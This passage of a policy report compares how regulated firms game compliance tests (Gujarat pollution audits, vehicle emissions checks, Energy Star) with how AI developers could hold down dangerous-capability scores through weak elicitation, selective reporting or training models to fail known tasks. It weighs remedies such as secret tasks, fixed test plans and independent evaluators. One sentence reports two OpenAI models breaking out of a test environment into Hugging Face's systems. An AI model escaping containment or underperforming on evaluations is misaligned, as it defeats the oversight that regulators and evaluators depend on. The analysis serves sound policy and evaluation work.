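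| Counting affiliates | A parent and its subsidiaries as one buyer | One company controls the other | Partners that cooperate without control |
| Intent test | Ban on structuring; rule against merger avoidance | The purpose was to evade the duty | Evaders with a plausible alternative reason |
| Powers below the line | Regional cash orders; Italian call-in power | Reasonable grounds or a concrete risk | Cases that never come to its attention |

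Aggregation and affiliate rules are the easiest to enforce because a person's motive is irrelevant, but legislators have to anticipate how people will divide the activity. An intent test can cover methods nobody foresaw, though it is harder to enforce because it depends on what someone was thinking.

### How AI laws use these tools

AI laws already contain aggregation rules, mostly for the computing power used to train a model. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company uses $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the original training and $3 \times 10^{25}$ for later training:

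$$8 \times 10^{25} + 3 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26}$$

A model can be above the line even if each stage of its development is below it. SB 53's heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a large technology group can't escape them by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with few sales.

The EU's AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life cycle, so the computing it uses counts toward the total. Computing used to generate synthetic training data can count too. Neither the Commission nor California has to show that a developer split its training to avoid the rules.

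These provisions don't address a dangerous-capability score that is low because of weak testing. A developer could report its computing power and revenue accurately but give its model 2 million tokens for a hacking test instead of 50 million, and a regulator would have no split activity to add back together.

The EU has something like a call-in power. The Commission can designate a model below the computing line as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line. Benchmark results are among the factors the Commission considers. This power could catch a strong model that needed unusually little computing power, but the Commission would need evidence of the model's abilities, which weak testing doesn't provide. A regulator would need much less evidence at the start if it only had to show reasonable grounds for ordering a stronger test, as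 the Treasury does for extra cash reports.

A rule could also aggregate test results by counting a model's highest score across all runs and saved versions. The regulator would need complete records but wouldn't have to prove motive, and a developer could no longer benefit from reporting only its lowest score. The developer could still keep the highest score down by never running a strong test. To prevent this, a rule could look at substance, as the FTC does with mergers, and base the obligation on the score the model would get with adequate elicitation. Someone would then have to define "adequate" and run the test again.

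## Is a score more accurate when the maker does not run the test?

If an obligation depends on what a properly run test would find, the obvious choice is to have someone other than the maker run it. Under *self-certification*, the maker tests its own product and declares that it complies. Under *type approval*, an authority approves a design before sale, based on tests of a sample. A regulator can add a *confirmatory test* to either system by repeating the maker's test or hiring someone else to repeat it.

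### Three ways to certify a vehicle

The United States uses self-certification for vehicle safety. A maker declares that a new model meets the federal standards and can then sell it without anyone's approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys some models from dealers and has contractors test them.

American rules also leave most emissions and fuel economy testing to makers, but a maker needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a model. The EPA repeats about 15–20% of the makers' tests in its own laboratory.

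Under Europe's traditional system, a maker could apply for approval to the authority of any EU country, and that approval was valid throughout the EU. The maker paid a *technical service*, an outside test company that the authority had recognised, to run or witness the tests.

| | US vehicle safety | US emissions and fuel economy | European type approval before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the test vehicle? | Maker; NHTSA for later checks | Maker, under EPA rules | Maker |
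| Who runs the test? | Maker; NHTSA's contractors for later checks | Maker; EPA for repeats | Technical service |
| Who pays for the first test? | Maker | Maker | Maker |
| Who can penalise? | NHTSA, through recalls and fines | EPA, by refusing a certificate or going to court | Mainly the country that gave the approval |

The European system, in which makers ran the fewest tests on their own, still produced the taped-up test cars and the 55% gap between official and actual fuel use in the Netherlands. The technical services could follow the procedure exactly and still get a misleading result, because the maker had prepared the car in ways the rules allowed. Daihatsu's cheating in Japan also took place under type approval.

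### Hyundai and Kia's fuel ratings

In 2012, after drivers had complained about poor mileage, the EPA tested a Hyundai Elantra and got different results from the company's. It then investigated other models from Hyundai and its affiliate Kia. That November the two companies lowered the ratings of about 900,000 cars from the 2011 to 2013 model years, mostly by one or two miles per gallon.

The main error was in the cars' coast-down resistance, which laboratories use to set their rollers. A repeat test that relies on the maker's figure will therefore reproduce the error. A regulator can find such an error only by measuring the resistance independently.

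The US government alleged that Hyundai and Kia had chosen favourable results from many tests instead of averaging them, and had relied mainly on runs with a tailwind. An AI developer that tests a model three times and reports only the lowest score would be doing much the same. The companies blamed procedural errors. In 2014 they agreed to pay a civil penalty of $100 million and give up emissions credits that the government valued at more than $200 million. The settlement covered about 1.2 million cars, so the penalty and credits together came to roughly $250 per car.

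The case shows that a regulator with its own laboratory can correct a maker's figures, but if it repeats only one test in five or six, false ratings may stay in place for years. Repeating a predictable test would not have caught Volkswagen either, because its diesels passed the official cycle no matter who ran it.

### Auditors hired by the plants they measure

The best evidence on outside testers comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), which reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how it audited industrial plants. A low pollution reading protected a plant from penalties, so plants had the same kind of incentive as an AI developer near a danger threshold.

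Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in its wastewater and smoke. The system had several safeguards. Audit teams needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

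Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

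- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

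The researchers scored each auditor's accuracy by comparing the auditor's readings with the repeat readings. They expressed the difference in standard deviations so that they could combine different pollutants, then averaged the results for water and air. An auditor whose readings matched the repeat readings exactly would score zero.

### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors there did not expect these checks, and the results had no effect on their pay.

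The difference was largest for suspended particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings were. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, compared with 59% in the repeat readings.

The repeat readings did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings had, so Duflo and colleagues could conclude that auditors were inventing compliant readings. If plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have clustered there. Sallee and Slemrod lacked this kind of evidence to rule out an honest explanation for the clustering of cars under the Gas Guzzler Tax. Auditors also failed to record that some plants were very clean, probably because writing down a figure just under the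 limit was cheaper than measuring.

Across all the pollutants, the researchers' estimates imply roughly the following shares of readings within the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 23 percentage points, or 80%, but did not eliminate them. For particles, 39% of auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

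Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, a gap that can't be explained by better firms volunteering for the new system because it paid more. The firms' staff evidently knew how to measure pollution, and the terms they worked under influenced whether they reported it.

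### Did the plants become cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The average fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, which is borderline statistically significant. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before and had high readings for other pollutants.

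The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from plants far above the limit, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A plant with an accurate reading just above the limit therefore faced little risk of these penalties and had little reason to act on the reading.

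The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. These figures rely on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The new system combined random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and pay for accuracy at every plant it covered, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would have less effect if plants could still hire the most lenient auditors.

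Accuracy pay began only in the second year, so the timing gives some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started, with no similar change at the other plants. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because something else might have changed at the same time. Repeat readings also seem to have improved accuracy independently, since auditors working under the old system became more accurate after a surprise check at one of their plants.

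The experiment does not show whether the new system would last. Over a longer period, auditors might start colluding with the people who check them. The plants also did not pay for their own audits, because the central fund came from money raised for the study. A permanent system could instead charge plants a compulsory fee. This should preserve most of the incentive to report accurately, as long as the fee does not depend on the result and the plant cannot choose its auditor, but the experiment did not test it.

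### Inspection stations that compete for drivers

In New York State, drivers choose who tests their car's emissions instead of being assigned a tester at random. The state licenses private garages, petrol stations and dealers to do the tests. It fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't attract drivers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) uses 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 to examine whether stations competed by being lenient.

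Stations passed 93% of cars. Each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, that increase equals about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the year and neighbourhood.

Bennett and colleagues also tested whether nearby stations were learning from one another how to rig tests. They looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city or university. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when they had more neighbours. Competition also had a larger effect on older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets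 indicators that normally take some driving to become ready. Older cars were easier to pass this way because the rules allowed two unready indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars.

Stations had a reason to please drivers. Someone whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a car owner's repairs can be worth far more to a station than an $11 test. New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

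The effect of one extra competitor is small, and the study was not an experiment, so it can't rule out every other difference between crowded and quiet areas. But the estimate covers only the leniency that an extra competitor adds, not the leniency stations would show without one. Earlier studies of tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed. Enforcement did not remove the problem in New York, where the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, revoked 66 stations' licences and suspended 109.

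Evidence from Chile suggests that limiting competition between vehicle inspection stations can reduce misreporting. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that stations began misreporting as soon as they had to compete. Giving each local market to a single station lowered approval rates and produced lasting cuts in emissions, without making the service worse. Companies could still compete for the right to run the station, which keeps some pressure on costs, but a driver who fails the test cannot turn to a more lenient station nearby.

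### A petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star, a US government label for energy-efficient products, shows what can happen when an authority accepts makers' figures without checking them. The label helps products qualify for tax credits and rebates, and federal agencies generally have to buy products that carry it or meet a similar standard. Investigators for GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) set up four fake companies and sought the label for 20 products that did not exist.

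The programme certified 15 of the products, rejected two and had not responded about three when the investigation ended. One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Real companies contacted two of the fake companies to buy their products.

Only four of the 20 products required independent verification. The requirement worked in two cases, where Energy Star had named a specific firm to do the checking. In a third, GAO bypassed it by falsely certifying that an air cleaner met a safety standard for ozone. Four cases are too few to compare kinds of verification, but the two successes fit the Gujarat evidence that it matters who chooses the checker.

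The investigation tested the application process, so it could not show how many real products with the label were inefficient. GAO did not examine the checks on products already in shops. Officials said that those checks, and makers' tests of their competitors' products, maintained standards.

New rules took effect on 1 January 2011, GAO reported. Makers now need approval from an independent certification body, based on tests in an EPA-recognised laboratory. More than 20 such bodies and 500 laboratories take part, according to ENERGY STAR. A maker's own laboratory could still run a test if someone witnessed or supervised it, according to *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* in Consulting-Specifying Engineer.

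Certification bodies must also retest at least 5–20% of the different products in each category every year. Under ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products*, the certification body selects from the products it has approved, an outside laboratory tests them, and the brand owner pays. The EPA can nominate up to half of the products for retesting, and the certification body must choose the rest at random (ENERGY STAR), so the brand owner can't limit the checks to its best products.

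The rate of retesting affects how long a false rating is likely to survive. If a certification body tests 10% of products at random each year, a product with a false rating has only a 10% chance of selection in one year. Over five years the chance is

$$1-0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

A company with ten such products has about a 65% chance of having at least one tested in a given year. Random checks are therefore better at catching a company that cheats routinely than one that cheats once, if a failure prompts the regulator to examine the company's other products.

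In 2023, certification bodies retested 1,218 models and found that 94% complied, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). The EPA disqualified 74 models that year, some of which may have failed an earlier test. Lighting products accounted for 45 of the 74, although they made up about 11% of the models tested. The 94% figure is not directly comparable with GAO's result because GAO's products were fictitious. The figure may understate compliance across the programme if the EPA nominated the products it suspected most.

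The EPA had already responded to problems with light bulbs. From 2013, it required companies with failed compact fluorescent bulbs to pay for extra tests of other bulbs from the same manufacturer and document better quality control. ENERGY STAR reports that the disqualification rate then fell "meaningfully", but gives no figure on that page. *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) reports that the EPA and the Energy Department completed a transition plan for the programme in September 2026.

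### Europe's reform of type approval

Before Europe's reform, a country that found a problem with a car approved elsewhere often could do little about it. In 2016, Germany's transport ministry reported that some Fiat models reduced their exhaust treatment after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test. Italy had approved the cars, and only Italy could withdraw the approval, but it disagreed that they broke the rules. Fiat Chrysler denied wrongdoing. That December, the European Commission began legal action against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom for failing to penalise Volkswagen, whose cars they had approved.

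The EU adopted a new regulation in May 2018 and has applied it since September 2020. Each country must now test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. Countries can act against unsafe or non-compliant vehicles that another country approved. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

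The law requires few tests. About 10.6 million new cars were registered in the EU in 2024, which implies a minimum of about 265 tests the following year, plus some for vans and lorries. Germany, with about 2.8 million, would have to run 70. A well-chosen test can expose a fault in hundreds of thousands of identical cars, so even a small programme can be useful. But these minimums don't show how many tests countries complete, how well they choose the vehicles or what they do about failures.

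The Commission does not appear to have used its power to fine a maker. This could mean that makers now comply, that the tests miss violations or that the Commission prefers to negotiate, so the lack of fines is not evidence that the reform worked. The fall in diesel emissions does not show that it worked either, since road tests of new models began three years before the reform took effect.

The Commission had also proposed ending the direct financial link between makers and technical services. The final regulation strengthened audits of the services but left that link in place. It added repeat tests and stronger penalties, both of which a maker should fear, but the maker can still choose who runs the first test.

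### What makes a tester independent?

Separate ownership alone did little to make scores more accurate. Gujarat's auditors and New York's inspection stations were independent companies, but they depended on customers who wanted a particular result and could go elsewhere. There is fairly strong evidence that taking away the customer's choice of tester helps, because false reports fell when the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors, and approval rates fell when Chile gave drivers only one local station. Chile's result also suggests that this can help without the other changes made in Gujarat.

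Who pays the tester seems to matter less than whether the payment depends on the result. A maker can fund a test without controlling it if someone else sets the fee, assigns the tester and decides who gets the next contract. An AI developer that pays an outside evaluator, and can choose not to rehire it after an unwelcome report, has much the same power over it as a Gujarat plant had over its auditor.

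Even a tester with no reason to please the maker needs an ordinary sample of the product and independent measurements of anything that affects the result. Otherwise the tester may accurately measure a specially prepared car, or repeat the error in Hyundai's coast-down figures. Somebody also has to act on the result. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were mainly those at serious risk of closure if their emissions were reported accurately.

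## Which safeguards now apply to AI threshold scores, and would they work?

The European Union and California can now penalise AI developers, as Gujarat's regulator could penalise polluting plants. They let developers define their own capability thresholds in a safety framework and then hold them to that framework. Neither has set a test score that a model must stay under.

### The European code of practice

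The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the Act. Most leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta declined.

To limit under-elicitation, the code requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model, for example with better agent software or further training. Their testers need access to a version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't lower the score. The code treats 20 business days as a sign that testers have enough time for most tests, whereas OpenAI reportedly gave some testers of o3 less than a week.

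Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than a comparable one already judged safe, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation. The code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, and signatories choose their own evaluators.

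Signatories must assign responsibility within their companies for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risk, as DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. A separate assurance role could help with the kind of problem Daihatsu had, where one department both ran and documented the crash tests.

The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

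The Commission can fine developers for negligence as well as intent, so it doesn't have to prove that a developer wanted a low score. American prosecutors couldn't rely on negligence in cash structuring cases. The Commission would still have to show that the developer's elicitation fell short of the state of the art, which changes every few months. The unit that would evaluate models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

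For the safeguards to work, the AI Office also has to find out when something goes wrong. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for public complaints and for whistleblowers.

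### California and New York

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds and how it uses third parties. When a developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside evaluation.

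The law does not require outside evaluation or set a minimum testing effort. A developer that makes only one attempt per task breaks the law if its framework promised ten, but not if it promised nothing about attempts. A developer can also change its promises, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore lawfully raise a threshold shortly before a model reached it.

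SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception should protect an honest developer whose test turns out to have been weak. A developer that left out inconvenient test runs could also try to claim the exception if it had a plausible reason for the omission.

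Two other provisions would help an investigator. Every three months, developers must normally send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. This includes models that never go on sale, like Anthropic's Model 2, but the public can't see the summaries. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

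Employees may be the best source of evidence about why a test was weak. Developers are barred from stopping covered employees from reporting a violation of the law or a danger to public safety, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Another firm, Steptoe, says employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That may matter for threshold scores, because developers often hire outside specialists to run dangerous-capability tests.

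New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that Illinois has also adopted a framework modelled on SB 53.

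Congress has passed no equivalent. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Newer proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

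### Fines and the cost of crossing

In the invented example from earlier, crossing a threshold costs a developer $50 million and holding the score down costs $2 million. A fine can deter the developer from holding the score down only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds $48 million.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of computing. It would have capped them at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The table assumes that the developer spent $500 million on computing and has a turnover of $10 billion.

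| Law | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | Cannot deter |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $50 million | 96% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), later violations | $150 million | 32% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 16% |

Even if California caught this developer every time, the developer would still be $47 million ahead. The state would need to prove 48 separate violations to remove the gain. A fine of $1 million a day, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would remove it in seven weeks. Europe's fines look adequate for a large company, but the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover below $1.6 billion would be less than $48 million.

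These comparisons probably overstate how tempting it is to break the law, because developers have cheaper lawful options. Under SB 53, the obligations that follow from crossing a threshold come largely from the developer's own framework. A company that finds them too expensive can rewrite the framework and publish its reasons without paying a fine.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* said the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had recently signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, meaning that they should hold no shares in the company they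 evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR's terms have varied a good deal within a few months.

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review published 20 October | Only the company's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment published 5 November | Internal data, about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information |
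| Access announced 15 October | Tools and systems, for a team of six | No veto over risk analysis, but could require some redactions |

The October review concerned the risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company's wishes in high-stakes settings. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic's heavy redactions in November showed that a power to redact can affect readers more than an unused veto. METR reduced the damage by listing the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

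The newest terms are better, at least as written. METR's team can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

For the problem of low scores, the most important kind of access is the ability to run a model. Brinsa writes that METR relied on records and interviews for its November assessment, neither requesting nor receiving access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. An evaluator without that access can notice that a test looks weak but can't repeat it with more effort. For an earlier report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did let METR test internal models and read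 their reasoning, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies approved which non-public evidence appeared in that report but had no editorial control.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks.

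SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges's reasons include that the tokens METR receives are worth money, that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that about 35 employees can't keep track of a company with thousands. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through two intermediaries, to investors in Anthropic, but can't prove that anyone meant the money to reach METR. The main objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

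Gyges goes too far in treating METR as captured. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate while accepting Anthropic's conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. The objection about dismissal is harder to answer, given what happened in Gujarat. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money the way the auditors there needed their fees, but it does need access, which Anthropic controls.

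### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Even accurate findings achieve little if nobody responds to them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a safety hazard. The paper classed 179 of those 211 as involving significant risk.

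In 154 of the 179 cases (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often developers did nothing, because a developer that fixed a problem quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. But regulators, customers and evaluators deciding what to retest can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. A rule requiring developers to reply in writing to every serious finding would provide most of this missing information with little effort, even if it gave no one the power to order a remedy.

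### Requiring more effort

A minimum elicitation standard would stop developers from lowering a score in the easiest way, which is to put less effort into elicitation. The minimum is hard to choose because models released since late 2025 benefit from token budgets that would not have helped earlier models. A token budget fixed in regulation would have gone out of date within months, and developers would have had little reason to exceed it.

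The European code's phrase "state of the art" doesn't go out of date, but people can dispute what it means. A relative standard might be easier to enforce. A regulator could require testers to keep adding tokens until a tenfold increase raises the score by less than one point, or to put at least as much effort into a danger test as the developer puts into the benchmarks it advertises. A company could evade the second rule only by putting less effort into those benchmarks too, which would lower its advertised scores and reduce its sales.

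Testers can increase the effort in automated hacking tests by changing a setting, so cost is a weak objection there. It is a reasonable objection for trials in which volunteers attempt laboratory work, because testers can't scale those up the same way.

### Assuming the worst until a test rules it out

Another proposal is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise. This causes false alarms, potentially many of them.

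Suppose 30 models take a 50-task test with a threshold of 50%. Ten have a true success rate of 30%, ten of 40% and ten of 52%. One rule applies the obligations when a model's score reaches the threshold, and another applies them when the upper end of the score's 95% confidence interval does.

| Rule | Models over the line that escape | Models under the line that face duties |
|---|---|---|
| Score reaches 50% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
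| Upper end reaches 50% | 0.2 | 8.0 |

The stricter rule catches about three more dangerous models and also imposes obligations on seven more models that aren't dangerous. If the obligations cost $50 million per model, developers would spend about $110 million on unneeded safeguards for each extra dangerous model caught. SB 53 defines a catastrophic incident as one that could cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Assuming $1 billion in damage per incident, the stricter rule would pay for itself if safeguards prevented one such incident for every nine extra dangerous models caught.

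Larger tests would reduce the false alarms, but the rule works less well when no test can show that the danger is absent. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule the danger out, and the same reasoning would apply to any stronger model. Once the obligations apply to everything a company builds, the company gains nothing from measuring the ability carefully. A regulator would still have to require tests to know how quickly the danger was growing.

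The rule also needs a minimum standard of effort beside it, because a confidence interval doesn't account for weak elicitation.

### Plans fixed in advance and full records

A developer can score below a threshold by repeating a test until the score is low enough, or by swapping tasks or saved versions of the model after seeing results. A dated plan, filed with a regulator before testing starts, would prevent this if it named the version, the tasks, the budget and the scoring method.

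A testing plan fixed in advance can miss new risks, which is why Anthropic dropped evaluations specified in advance. A rule could let developers add tests at any time but never let an added test cancel a high score from a planned one. Developers would then have a reason not to add tests, because the results could only hurt them. A fixed plan also doesn't help much if it was weak to begin with.

Full reporting would expose weak plans. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what developers should disclose about a test, including how it relates to a real threat, how it was built and scored, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how certain the results are and how people perform on the same tasks. The first version covers chemical and biological tests. With that information, an outsider could have asked much earlier where Anthropic's fivefold threshold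 came from and how skilled its participants were.

A developer can describe one test thoroughly and leave out another, so a regulator would also need the logs of every run. But publishing everything would help attackers and competitors. According to the news summary service PulseAugur, METR has acknowledged that its own disclosure proposal could also lead developers to avoid looking for risks they would have to reveal. METR suggests levels of disclosure, with the most sensitive material going only to governments, selected researchers or trusted intermediaries.

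Tiered disclosure addresses secrecy but not developers' reluctance to look for problems. Overcoming that reluctance would require a duty to run certain tests, and lighter penalties for problems developers report than for problems someone else finds.

### Tasks the developer has not seen

Keeping the tasks secret prevents a developer from preparing a model for them. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer that wants a high score. They prove that if the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer may neglect every other ability. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a set the developer can't see, the developer does best by improving on everything it thinks might come up.

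Secrecy wears off as the developer sees more tasks. Let $k$ be the number of tasks in each round of testing, $t$ the number of rounds, $N$ the number of all possible tasks and $B$ the largest possible difference between two models on one task. Under favourable assumptions about what the developer knows at the start, the loss to society from its specialising is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 rounds of ten tasks, the limit is about $0.67B$. With 50 tasks per round it rises to $2B$, which is no guarantee, since the loss can never exceed $B$. Using fewer tasks per round lowers the limit but makes the score noisier. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, the average of ten tasks has a standard error of about 13 points, and the average of 50 has one of about 6. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can avoid this trade-off only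 by continually adding new kinds of task, which takes expertise and money.

Their theory concerns developers that want to score high. A developer that wants to score low also gains from knowing the tasks, because it can train the model to refuse or fail only those. Secret tasks would make such narrow training much less effective, just as crash-testing both sides of a car exposes a design that protects only the driver. But a developer could still lower the score by allowing few attempts and a small budget, so the evaluator also has to run the secret tasks itself.

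Running a secret test may reveal it to the developer, who can log what evaluators send to a model on its servers. Outsiders also can't check the quality of a secret test. Banks made the same complaint about the Federal Reserve's stress test models.

### Testing again after release

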